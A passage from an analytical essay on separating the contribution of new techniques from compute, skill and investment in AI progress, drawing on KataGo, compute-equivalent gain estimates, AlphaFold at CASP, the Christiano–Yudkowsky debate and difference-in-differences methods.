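| What Wu removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games finish | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the failures out of the training examples | 1.25 times |
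| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as an extra exercise | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 times |

Several of these ideas had predecessors elsewhere. The whole-board layers resemble a method from image classification, and Facebook's researchers had already used the opponent's reply to train a network on human games.

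The six factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because these runs lasted only about two days and several of the improvements were still becoming more valuable at the end. He attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering, but couldn't check this because he lacked the thousands of chips needed to repeat ELF's training.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo beat ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, but its later and stronger networks had used more than 15,000, about 29 times as many. The strength of the later networks therefore depends on both the better method, which made each GPU-day more productive, and the additional computing power.

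The techniques won't necessarily save as much computing power in another field. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) draws on KataGo's methods for a chess program and warns that their usefulness "still depends on the game", since chess and Go may need different balances between playing more games and searching each position more deeply.

### Compute-equivalent gain

KataGo's factor of 50 is an example of a compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the value of a better method as a multiple of compute:

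compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

The gain from a new technique is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 100 GPU-days and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5. Expressing the gain in terms of compute lets an analyst compare a better network with more compute. But the measure only works if the old method can eventually reach the same performance. If it stops improving before then, no amount of compute is enough and the gain is undefined.

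Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated such gains from historical data. They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, training data, publication date and loss on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models get larger and train on more data:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

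N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, while A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with time:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If a model from 2020 has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same size and data, the formula attributes the whole difference to five years of better methods. Fitting the formula to all the models gives the growth rates a and b.

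Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 would have improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They call this a naive extrapolation, and none of their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Over the same years, the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to better methods.

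These shares don't measure what the transformer contributed. For the step from an LSTM in 2016 to a transformer in 2018, the analysis gives 79% of the credit to the larger model and 21% to better methods. But the formula uses only a model's size, data and date, so the shares would have been the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM.

Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula with a separate term for transformers. They estimated that the transformer provided a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The separate term assumes that a transformer lowers loss by the same proportion at every size, so it excludes most of the interaction with compute by assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could be larger if the transformer is also "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute".

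### When better methods and more compute come together

Better methods and larger models often appeared at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this could bias the estimate. Some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and they can test a method on small models before deciding how much data and compute to give it.

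If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates how fast methods are improving. The opposite bias can occur when a laboratory with much better methods leads its competitors with a modest dataset and sees no reason to pay for more data. The formula then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates how fast methods are improving.

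Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, assuming that methods improved by 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but even the direction of the error is uncertain.

He also offers some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in their estimate. The rate of progress in the formula is inversely proportional to β, so this suggests that their estimated rate is about nine times too high.

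That correction is probably much too large. It divides the yearly growth rate by nine, and because growth compounds, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Direct experiments on very small models have since found a nearly eightfold gain, and larger models probably benefit more. Whitfill calls his figure a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The general objection still holds, and Whitfill would prefer experiments that deliberately vary the method or the compute.

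### Measuring LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTM mostly follows the recipe of Melis and colleagues, so it is a fairly strong baseline.

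Multiplying the gains from individual improvements can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain from several individual changes, including the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer. The product of these gains implied that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Nearly all of the mismatch comes from four changes that developers have made to transformers since 2017, such as a different way of encoding word order. The separate gains from these four changes multiply to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. The size of the mismatch is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues read the combined gains from curves fitted to many training runs. If they use individual runs instead, the gain is 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the full comparison, both still below the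 products of the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that replacing one part at a time creates mismatches, just as a Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. KataGo's factor of 9.1 also comes from multiplying separate ablations, so such mismatches could have made it too high, although Wu thinks short runs made it too low.

The transformer's advantage also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that no model can get its loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and they subtract that amount from every loss. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5.

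For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

loss above the floor = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Dividing one exponent by the other shows how quickly the gap widens. Whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain rises by a factor of about 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or 1.9.

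The figure of 29 already involves some extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁷ operations, which on the fitted curve gives a loss 2.9 above the floor. Reaching 2.5 on the same curve would take around 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the LSTM probably didn't get there within the experiment, though the transformer did.

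The larger gains rest on much longer extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023, when notable models used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they multiply three estimates:

- 352 times for replacing the LSTM with a transformer;
- 3.7 times for a better division of compute between model size and training data;
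- 2.6 times for improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale.

The total is about 3,360 times, which is less than a sixth of Ho and colleagues' 22,000 but much closer to it than the single-digit gains in the experiments. Calculating this total requires extending the curves to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

A small error in the exponents greatly changes the total over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves consistent with the results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might reduce the gap.

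The experiments could also understate the transformer's advantage. They used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may handle long texts better than recurrent networks do. The 7.9 was measured on small models and short passages, and the 3,360 is a scenario that depends on the curves staying straight.

### What the question means when the benefit grows with compute

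A technique's compute-equivalent gain can grow even if its reduction in loss doesn't. The table below uses the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues to compare an LSTM and a transformer with the same compute. The last column shows how many times less compute the transformer would need to match the LSTM. The gains are approximate because the constants are rounded, and the last row is an extrapolation.

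| Training compute (operations) | LSTM loss above the floor | Transformer loss above the floor | Difference | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.88 | 2.26 | 0.62 | 14 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 340 |

The transformer's advantage in loss is the same in the first and last rows, but its compute-equivalent gain is almost 50 times larger in the last. This is because, as the LSTM improves, it needs far more compute to close the same gap in loss. An analyst could therefore accurately report that the transformer's benefit barely changes with scale, if measuring it in loss, or that it grows enormously, if measuring it in compute.

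Suppose that a field moved from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations to a transformer trained with 10²². The loss above the floor would fall by 2.59, from 3.36 to 0.78 (with rounding). Switching to the transformer would account for 0.56 of this and compute for 2.03, whichever change came first, so on this scale they have fairly definite shares of about 22% and 78%. But an LSTM would need 7 times as much compute to match a transformer at the start, and 340 times as much at the end, so the transformer isn't worth a fixed multiple of compute. The stability of the shares is also partly luck, since two curves with other constants wouldn't give the same difference at both ends.

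The rate of progress also depends on which older method we use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The method stays the same, but each model trains with more compute than the last. The compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at about two. The gain over LSTMs grows without any new invention because larger compute budgets alone make the LSTM a worse alternative.

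Whether the technique or the compute caused a jump can therefore be answered only for a particular budget, older method and measure of performance. A laboratory choosing between an LSTM and a transformer should compare them at the budget it expects to have. A historian also has to consider that the budgets may have depended on the technique. If developers were willing to pay for 10²² operations only because transformers made good use of them, some of the 78% attributed to compute in the example is also an effect of the transformer. The loss curves can't show how much, because they describe how a model would perform at a given budget, not whether anyone would have paid for it.

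## Separating the technique from effort, skill and new organisations

Analysts can roughly measure compute, but they have no unit for skill, and nobody can rerun a research project with the same ideas and different people. Evidence about effort, skill and organisation is therefore mostly indirect, and consists of what rival teams achieved before and after a jump and what specialists thought at the time.

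Protein structure prediction has more of this evidence than most fields. DeepMind was an outsider when it first won CASP in 2018, and its rivals' scores from that contest and the next are on record. One of those rivals also published his explanations and forecasts at the time, so we can check which ones proved correct.

### How CASP works

Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested their programs every two years since 1994.

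*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how the contest's organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but haven't made public. Contestants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to send in predictions, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, 97 research groups took part.

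CASP's answers aren't public, so nobody can train on them. This avoids the problem of leaked test questions, which may have inflated the gains from random rewards. But each round uses different proteins and some rounds are harder than others, so comparisons within a round are safer than comparisons between rounds.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a protein's predicted backbone matches the real one. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds structure predictors and competed in 2018, gives a rough guide to the scores. Random predictions score about 20, predictions with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and predictions with an accurate overall shape about 70. Predictions that score above 90 also get the small details right.

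### The import that came before DeepMind

The best scores on the hardest proteins hardly moved for about ten years before 2012, then began to rise when researchers learned to use evolutionary clues. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other. A program can line up the sequences of many related proteins, find positions that tend to change together, and guess that they are neighbours.

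The result is a table with a number for each pair of positions, much like an image. Researchers therefore gave it to residual networks, a type of convolutional network that *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes as "commonly used for image recognition". In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi credits Jinbo Xu's academic group with the first serious version of this approach, published around the time of the 2016 contest.

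Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the accuracy of programs' most confident contact predictions stayed at around 20% until 2014, then rose to just under 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. They credit the first rise to better statistical methods and the second to convolutional networks.

So the technique from image recognition was already in use in the field when DeepMind arrived. It can help explain why everybody improved in 2018, but not why DeepMind improved more than the others.

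### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind's team of about ten came first at CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. CASP ranks teams by adding up their z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each prediction was above the average for that protein. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the next group's was 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

AlQuraishi compared the 2018 advance with the average progress per contest between 2012 and 2016, and found that the best score rose about 1.8 times as much. By AI Impacts' formula, this is 3.6 years of progress in two years, or a jump of 1.6 years. The baseline is short, and AlQuraishi says to take it with "a mountainful of salt". If the baseline included the flat decade before 2012, the earlier rate would be lower and the jump larger.

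The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the usual amount for one contest. That leaves about 0.8 of a contest's usual progress to be explained by whatever DeepMind had that Zhang's group didn't.

AlQuraishi's explanation begins with a few simple ideas. Earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, while AlphaFold predicted a probability for each possible distance between them. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a smooth function that is lowest when the distances are most likely, corrected it for general biases, and adjusted the protein's shape step by step until the function stopped falling. Most of the field, including DeepMind's researchers, believed that the folding step needed a much more complicated program. DeepMind switched to the simple method about halfway through the contest.

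AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from these ideas and half from the sophisticated engineering of the network that predicted the distances. No ablation supports this split, and it is hard to interpret because he also thinks DeepMind was unlikely to have found the ideas without the staff and computers to try many alternatives quickly. If he is right, the half he credits to ideas also depended on engineering, and a slower team probably wouldn't have achieved it.

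The ideas were also close to what academics already had. Xu's group had independently started to predict distances, but kept only the most likely one and used a fairly basic folding program. Zhang's group had an excellent folding program but still predicted contacts. The two groups didn't combine their methods because CASP groups mostly keep them secret until the results are out. AlQuraishi thinks that a combined system would "perhaps" have rivalled AlphaFold, but that without DeepMind it might not have appeared until 2020, about two years after AlphaFold.

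### Two forecasts for 2020

If half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas, other teams could reproduce that part of the gain once they learned the ideas. AlQuraishi drew this conclusion and predicted that academic groups would improve substantially "in fairly short order".

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that by 2020 other groups had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, and that automatic servers, some of them open to the public, roughly matched it. DeepMind had explained its method at the 2018 conference, but it published the full details only many months later and didn't release the code. Within two years, then, other groups had either acquired whatever skill the first AlphaFold required or found a substitute for it.

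The forecast's success is weaker support for AlQuraishi's explanation than it seems. In 2018 the runner-up trailed AlphaFold by only 0.8 of a contest's worth of ordinary progress, so one more contest at that pace would have taken it past AlphaFold's old score even if nobody had learned anything from DeepMind. A failed forecast would have been good evidence that the engineering was hard to copy, but the success is consistent with the other groups either copying the ideas or continuing to improve at their usual pace.

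AlQuraishi made another, more tentative forecast in the same essay. He thought people had left the conference a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and the benefit of its engineering might not recur.

In 2020 DeepMind was no longer a new entrant, and its lead was much larger. If newness had been the main cause of its success, the second jump should have been smaller than the first. We can therefore rule out a one-off benefit from approaching an old problem as a newcomer as the explanation for 2020. DeepMind's way of working may still have mattered, since that stayed the same.

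### The gap in 2020

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new system, now usually called AlphaFold 2. The table compares it with the best competitor on each measure. Errors are in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The z-scores come from *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

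| | AlphaFold 2 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. The organisers considered the best predictions for about two-thirds of the 96 targets as good as experiments, and other groups scored higher than DeepMind on only four targets.

How many years early this jump came depends a lot on which forecast we compare it with. In 2018, AlQuraishi extended the trend, including AlphaFold, to an average score of about 85 in 2022. The best predictions for the most difficult proteins reached roughly that level in 2020, about two years early. But he also expected, though he didn't publish this, that most proteins would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that standard, the result came most of a decade early.

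### Compute, handwork and people

AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, followed by four days of fine-tuning, or around 34,000 core hours in total. That is less than a third of what the largest convolutional network in Smith and colleagues' experiments needed on a newer chip. DeepMind actually used several times more compute, because it first trained a preliminary model and then trained five final models with different seeds. Nobody has published how much compute the failed experiments used. Training AlphaFold 2 would be expensive for an academic group, but it was ordinary for a large AI laboratory.

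DeepMind also used a lot of compute for each prediction during the contest, but this turned out to be mostly unnecessary. The program ran its main network several times with different samples of the related sequences. Jumper and colleagues later found that a single pass was eight times faster and very nearly as accurate. With a single pass, predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids took about a minute on one GPU.

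AlQuraishi had expected that DeepMind used raw computing power on problems that other groups would have to solve cleverly. After reading DeepMind's paper, he concluded "almost exactly the opposite" (*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, 2021). For example, the network saves a great deal of memory by training on pieces of proteins instead of whole ones. He thinks academics will have more trouble matching DeepMind's software engineers than its hardware.

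Some of the DeepMind staff's skill went into making the predictions. DeepMind competed in the category that allows human intervention, and its staff checked every prediction. The most laborious case was an RNA polymerase, a chain of 2,180 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 had trained on pieces of only 256 amino acids and folded parts of the long chain badly, so the researchers predicted several sections separately and gave the results back to the program as templates.

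| How DeepMind predicted the long protein | Average GDT_TS of its nine sections |
|---|---|
| Each section from its own sequence | 67.4 |
| Whole chain, no intervention | 76.7 |
| Whole chain, with sections as templates (submitted) | 85.4 |
| Whole chain, after more training on longer pieces | 86.5 |

The intervention raised the score by almost nine points, but the improved program scored slightly higher without it. Jumper and colleagues intervened on only a few other proteins and report that the final automatic system performs as well overall. Manual skill during the contest therefore explains very little of the lead, though the developers learned from it what to fix.

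The technique is also separate from the skill and effort that went into building the program. The main paper has 34 authors, compared with 15 to 20 people for AlphaGo, and 18 people shared first authorship of the summary DeepMind submitted to CASP. AlQuraishi sees this as a sign of how the team worked. In a university, a junior researcher needs a result with their own name on it, and leaves after a few years. DeepMind's researchers stayed, had few administrative duties and worked on one system together. But he still puts individual talent first, and thinks a different group inside DeepMind would probably have had a different result.

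Kryshtafovych and colleagues agree that DeepMind's team was larger than a typical academic group, but say it is unclear whether its computers were beyond an academic group's reach. They also point out that the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, divided among many competing groups. The rival factor is therefore how concentrated the effort was, rather than its total amount. This may well be the most important difference between DeepMind and the rest, but with only one team of this kind in the contest, we can't separate it from the talent of the team's members.

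### How much of AlphaFold 2 was imported

The convolutional networks in the first AlphaFold combine information from neighbouring cells of the table of pairs. The attention that AlphaFold 2 borrowed from language processing lets each position take information from any other, according to how relevant it seems. This should suit proteins, because amino acids that are far apart in the chain often end up side by side.

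AlphaFold 2 relied on more than attention, though. The table lists some of its main parts, where they came from and what we know about the effect of leaving them out.

| Part | Origin | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle attention | Attention, rearranged for distances | Still highly accurate if triangle multiplication stays |
| Triangle multiplication | Invented for AlphaFold 2 | Still highly accurate if triangle attention stays |
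| Invariant point attention | Attention, redesigned for shapes in space | Almost no loss if recycling stays |
| Recycling | Related to methods in computer vision | Little loss if invariant point attention stays, in AlQuraishi's reading |
| Guessing hidden parts of related sequences | BERT, a language model | Much worse for proteins with few known relatives |
| Training on the program's own confident predictions | Similar to a method from image recognition | Still high accuracy, but considerably lower |

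The two triangle operations rely on the fact that the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the possible distance from A to C. Whenever the network updates its representation of one pair of amino acids, it therefore uses the pairs that form a triangle with it. One operation does this with attention and the other with multiplication. Jumper and colleagues found that either operation alone is enough for high accuracy, but using both is better.

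Invariant point attention belongs to the structure module, the last part of the system, which produces the three-dimensional shape. It passes information between amino acids according to their positions in space, and gives the same result however the protein is rotated. In the published ablation, removing it made almost no difference as long as the system kept recycling, which feeds the finished prediction back into the whole network for another round. Many specialists had expected invariant point attention to be central to the system.

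AlQuraishi was shocked at first that removing invariant point attention alone lowered accuracy only slightly. He explains this by saying that invariant point attention and recycling both refine a rough shape. When DeepMind removed both, accuracy fell considerably. He reads the effect of removing only recycling as small too, although Jumper and colleagues say that recycling adds "markedly" to accuracy.

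So no percentage can express how much of AlphaFold 2 was imported. Its developers borrowed attention and two training methods, and designed most of the connections between the parts for proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues similarly think that DeepMind built directly on the CASP community's ideas for the 2018 contest, but mainly on its own ideas for the 2020 contest.

Attention may not have been necessary. By 2026, other researchers had built a descendant of this design whose main network uses no attention. This weakens the claim that progress in predicting protein structures depended on an invention from language processing. But it doesn't show that DeepMind could have done without attention in 2020, because the later design benefited from years of work on networks that used it.

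### Training on less data

AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures from a public database, so its rivals had access to them too. It also needed sequences of related proteins, and DeepMind had helped build a collection of 2.2 billion. That collection was also public, and several other teams in the contest used it.

Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the contest's proteins without BFD, a large collection of protein sequences, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Without MGnify, another large collection, it fell by 0.7. Without both it fell by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses, so each collection can largely replace the other. AlphaFold 2's first-choice predictions averaged 88 points, so it would still have scored about 82 with neither. This suggests that having more sequences wasn't the main reason for its lead.

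To find out how much the structures mattered, researchers needed to retrain the system, but DeepMind hadn't released the code for that. Outsiders rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from the published description as OpenFold. The full training set contains about 132,000 different experimental structures and some 270,000 predicted ones. The OpenFold team retrained the system many times on smaller sets, some of which left out whole groups of similar shapes, to test whether the program could predict kinds of shape missing from its training data.

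OpenFold's accuracy held up surprisingly well even when large groups of structures were missing from its training data. It did better still when trained on small sets that covered many kinds of shape, some with as few as 1,000 experimental structures, less than 1% of the full number. It also reached about 90% of its final accuracy after roughly 3% of the training time.

These results count against explanations based on the quantity of data or on long training runs, with two reservations. First, a version with 90% of the finished system's accuracy can have much less than 90% of its lead. If, hypothetically, the finished system scored 90 and its best rival 70, that version would score 81 and have just over half of the lead. Second, although a set of 1,000 structures is small, the program still compares each protein with its relatives among billions of sequences.

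OpenFold's builders also knew from the start which design would work. They measured how much compute and data it takes to train AlphaFold 2, but we still don't know how much it took to invent it.

### How long it would have taken the others

Shortly after the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi and a friend discussed how far academic researchers were behind DeepMind. AlQuraishi thought they would have needed ten years to match its result on their own, while his friend thought two. AlQuraishi then wondered if he had been too harsh, but when the full paper came out in 2021, he settled on at least five or six years.

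Two to ten years is a wide range, but the reason he last changed his mind is informative. He had always known how accurate the predictions were, but he learned from the paper how many separate ideas had gone into the system, enough for six or seven good papers in his view. If one group publishes each idea and others have to notice it, reproduce it and add the next, the whole process takes years.

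His estimate is one person's judgement, and an academic whose own approach has just lost may unintentionally exaggerate or play down the gap. We also can't use it to measure what DeepMind itself contributed, because it compares AlphaFold 2 with the academic system as it was, with its two-year cycle, secrecy and small groups. If a second company had started a team like DeepMind's in 2018, the delay might have been much shorter.

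We also can't find out by waiting until 2025 or 2026, five to six years after the contest, because by then everyone in the field had read the paper and could run the code.

RoseTTAFold is the obvious objection to an estimate of several years. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues presented the system in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), published on the same day as DeepMind's paper. It was developed in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose team had finished second at CASP in 2020. The system had been running in a continuous blind test since mid-May 2021, less than six months after the CASP conference. On the CASP proteins, it beat every team except DeepMind's.

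But Baek and colleagues had heard DeepMind's talk. They list five features of AlphaFold 2 that the talk described, including attention in place of convolution, direct use of the related sequences, and training the whole system at once from sequence to shape. Then they tried different combinations of them. They also knew that the problem had a solution, which helps a research group a lot when it is deciding what to work on for half a year. RoseTTAFold therefore shows how long academics needed with a good hint, which makes it a flawed guide to how long they would have needed without one.

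AlQuraishi proposes a better comparison, between the Baker group's 2018 system and the one it used at the 2020 contest, before the group had heard about AlphaFold 2. He thinks even that improvement owed a lot to the first AlphaFold. DeepMind influenced all academic progress in the field after 2018.

RoseTTAFold is more useful as evidence about how much DeepMind's organisation mattered. A university laboratory received the main ideas in outline, with no code and no paper. It lacked DeepMind's staff, and its GPUs had too little memory to train on large proteins whole. Even so, an early version with attention and two parallel streams of information did considerably better than the laboratory's entry in the contest. The ideas alone shouldn't have helped much if DeepMind's organisation had been the main cause of the jump. Baek and colleagues improved the system further by adding a third stream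 of their own, which works on the protein's shape in space.

They say that the system was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and that smaller models, a different design or less computing per prediction could each be the reason. So engineering and hardware may explain some of the remaining gap. But a large part of the lead could be passed on in a conference talk. We can't infer that a university laboratory would have come up with the contents of that talk, which is what the disagreement about effort and insight is about.

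### Investment or insight

Two writers on AI safety, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated the general version of this question in an exchange published in 2021. They used past technologies as evidence about how suddenly AI is likely to advance.

Christiano expects big jumps mainly where little has been invested. If many capable people are already trying to improve something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version before anybody builds the very good one, so progress looks smooth. A neglected field lacks these competitors, so the first serious team to enter it makes years' worth of available improvements at once.

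Yudkowsky gives more weight to insight. People can overlook an important idea for a long time, even if they have money and strong reasons to look for it, and a design may work badly until the last piece is in place. On this view, performance can jump even in a crowded field when one team understands something the others don't.

Protein structure prediction seems to support Christiano, because the evidence is what we would expect if nobody had made a serious attempt before. AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that drug companies, which had the most to gain, had spent virtually nothing on the problem. Academic laboratories had almost no professional software engineers. About ten people were enough to beat every other group, mostly with ideas that other groups had already partly developed, and the jump amounted to less than two years of progress by AlQuraishi's measure.

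The second contest is Yudkowsky's best example. AlQuraishi counts dozens of academic groups that had worked for decades on what he calls a central problem of biochemistry. After 2018 they all knew that deep learning worked and that DeepMind was ahead. They had two years to respond, the same public data and more people in total, and they did improve. DeepMind still won by far more than before, with a system that relied much less on brute force than people expected and included many new ideas.

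Christiano's side can reply that the investment that matters is the size of the largest coordinated team, not the combined staff of a hundred small groups, none of which could put twenty people on one design. Protein structure prediction was a busy field by total effort, but it had very little coordinated effort until DeepMind came. The reply is reasonable, and AlQuraishi's description of academic life supports it. But we have to use the same measure in every field. If we count total effort where there was no jump and coordinated effort where there was one, no jump could ever count against the theory.

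The two views also overlap more than the debate suggests. DeepMind's resources allowed it to test many ideas quickly, and the ideas that survived made the system work. Investment and insight can then both have caused the jump in Mackie's sense, as parts of one set of conditions that together were sufficient for it. The actual disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about how reliably investment produces the right idea.

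To separate the effect of a technique from that of investment, we would need to observe several teams of similar size and budget working on the same problem at the same time, without seeing one another's methods. If they reach about the same level within a year or so, investment was enough and the particular insight wasn't essential. If one team is several years ahead of equally well-funded rivals, it had an advantage that funding doesn't explain. We could also record the size of the largest team in many fields before anyone knows which fields will jump. Christiano should then expect the big jumps to come mostly from fields with small teams, and Yudkowsky should expect a much weaker pattern.

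The protein contest doesn't provide this test, because only one team of DeepMind's size took part. The 2018 evidence fits Christiano's view a little better, and the 2020 evidence fits Yudkowsky's. I put more weight on 2020, because by then the field had seen DeepMind's 2018 result.

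## Comparing groups that adopted the same technique

Speech recognition, chess and weather forecasting offer better comparisons between groups than the protein contest does.

An analyst can follow one group that adopts a technique while its data, machines and staff stay nearly constant. If its results suddenly improve, few other factors can explain the change, though the technique might work only for that group. The analyst can also compare several groups that have little in common apart from the technique. If they all improve, the hardware or talent of any one group probably doesn't explain it, but anything else they share still might.

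### Subtracting the progress that would have come anyway

Most groups improve a little from year to year without any new technique. To allow for this, economists subtract the change among groups that did not adopt it, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

In an invented example, adopters' error falls from 27% to 18% over two years, while non-adopters' error falls from 27% to 25%. The adopters improved by 9 points, but 2 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the technique is 7 points:

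(18 − 27) − (25 − 27) = −9 + 2 = −7

The estimate depends on the error that adopters would have had without the technique, which nobody observed. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains the parallel trends assumption used to estimate it. The assumption is that, without the technique, the adopters' average error would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' did. The two groups can start at different levels of error.

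That is a strong assumption for AI laboratories, since a laboratory often adopts a technique just when it gets new money and machines. If faster computers alone would have brought the adopters down to 23%, the technique's effect is only 5 points. Analysts usually check whether the two groups were improving at the same pace before the adoption, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences. The usual method of calculating margins of error also requires many groups on each side, and in AI there may be one adopter and a handful of competitors.

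The method also assumes that the non-adopters copied none of the technique. If they borrowed part of it and owed one of their two points to it, the real effect is 8 points instead of 7. David Baker's laboratory, for example, could no longer be counted as a non-adopter once it built RoseTTAFold with ideas from DeepMind's talk. Another assumption is that the technique has no effect before it is adopted. A laboratory that has decided to switch may neglect its old system for months, which worsens the "before" score and exaggerates the improvement.

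If a technique works, soon no non-adopters are left to serve as a comparison group. Comparing late adopters with early ones instead can be badly misleading. Suppose the early adopters are still learning to use the technique and gain another 6 points from it in the year when the late adopters start and gain 4. Subtracting the early adopters' gain from the late adopters' gives an estimated effect of −2 points, although the technique helped both groups.

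A group that adopts a technique can avoid most of these problems by running the old method itself, on the same data and at about the same time as the new one, and measuring the old method's performance instead of estimating it.

### Deep networks in speech recognition

Around 2010, most speech recognisers combined a hidden Markov model, which represented the order and timing of sounds, with a Gaussian mixture model, which scored how well a short stretch of audio matched each sound. About twenty years earlier, researchers had tried replacing the mixture model with a neural network, but they lacked the hardware and training methods for networks with many layers, and networks with few layers didn't perform well enough to displace it.

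In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) report the results when researchers tried deep networks again. Groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote the paper together. The three companies tested the networks on five tasks and compared them with their own systems of the older kind. The figures are percentages of words wrong, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences with a mistake.

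| Task | Hours of training audio | Deep network | Older method, same data | Older method, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, test 1 | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, test 2 | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | |
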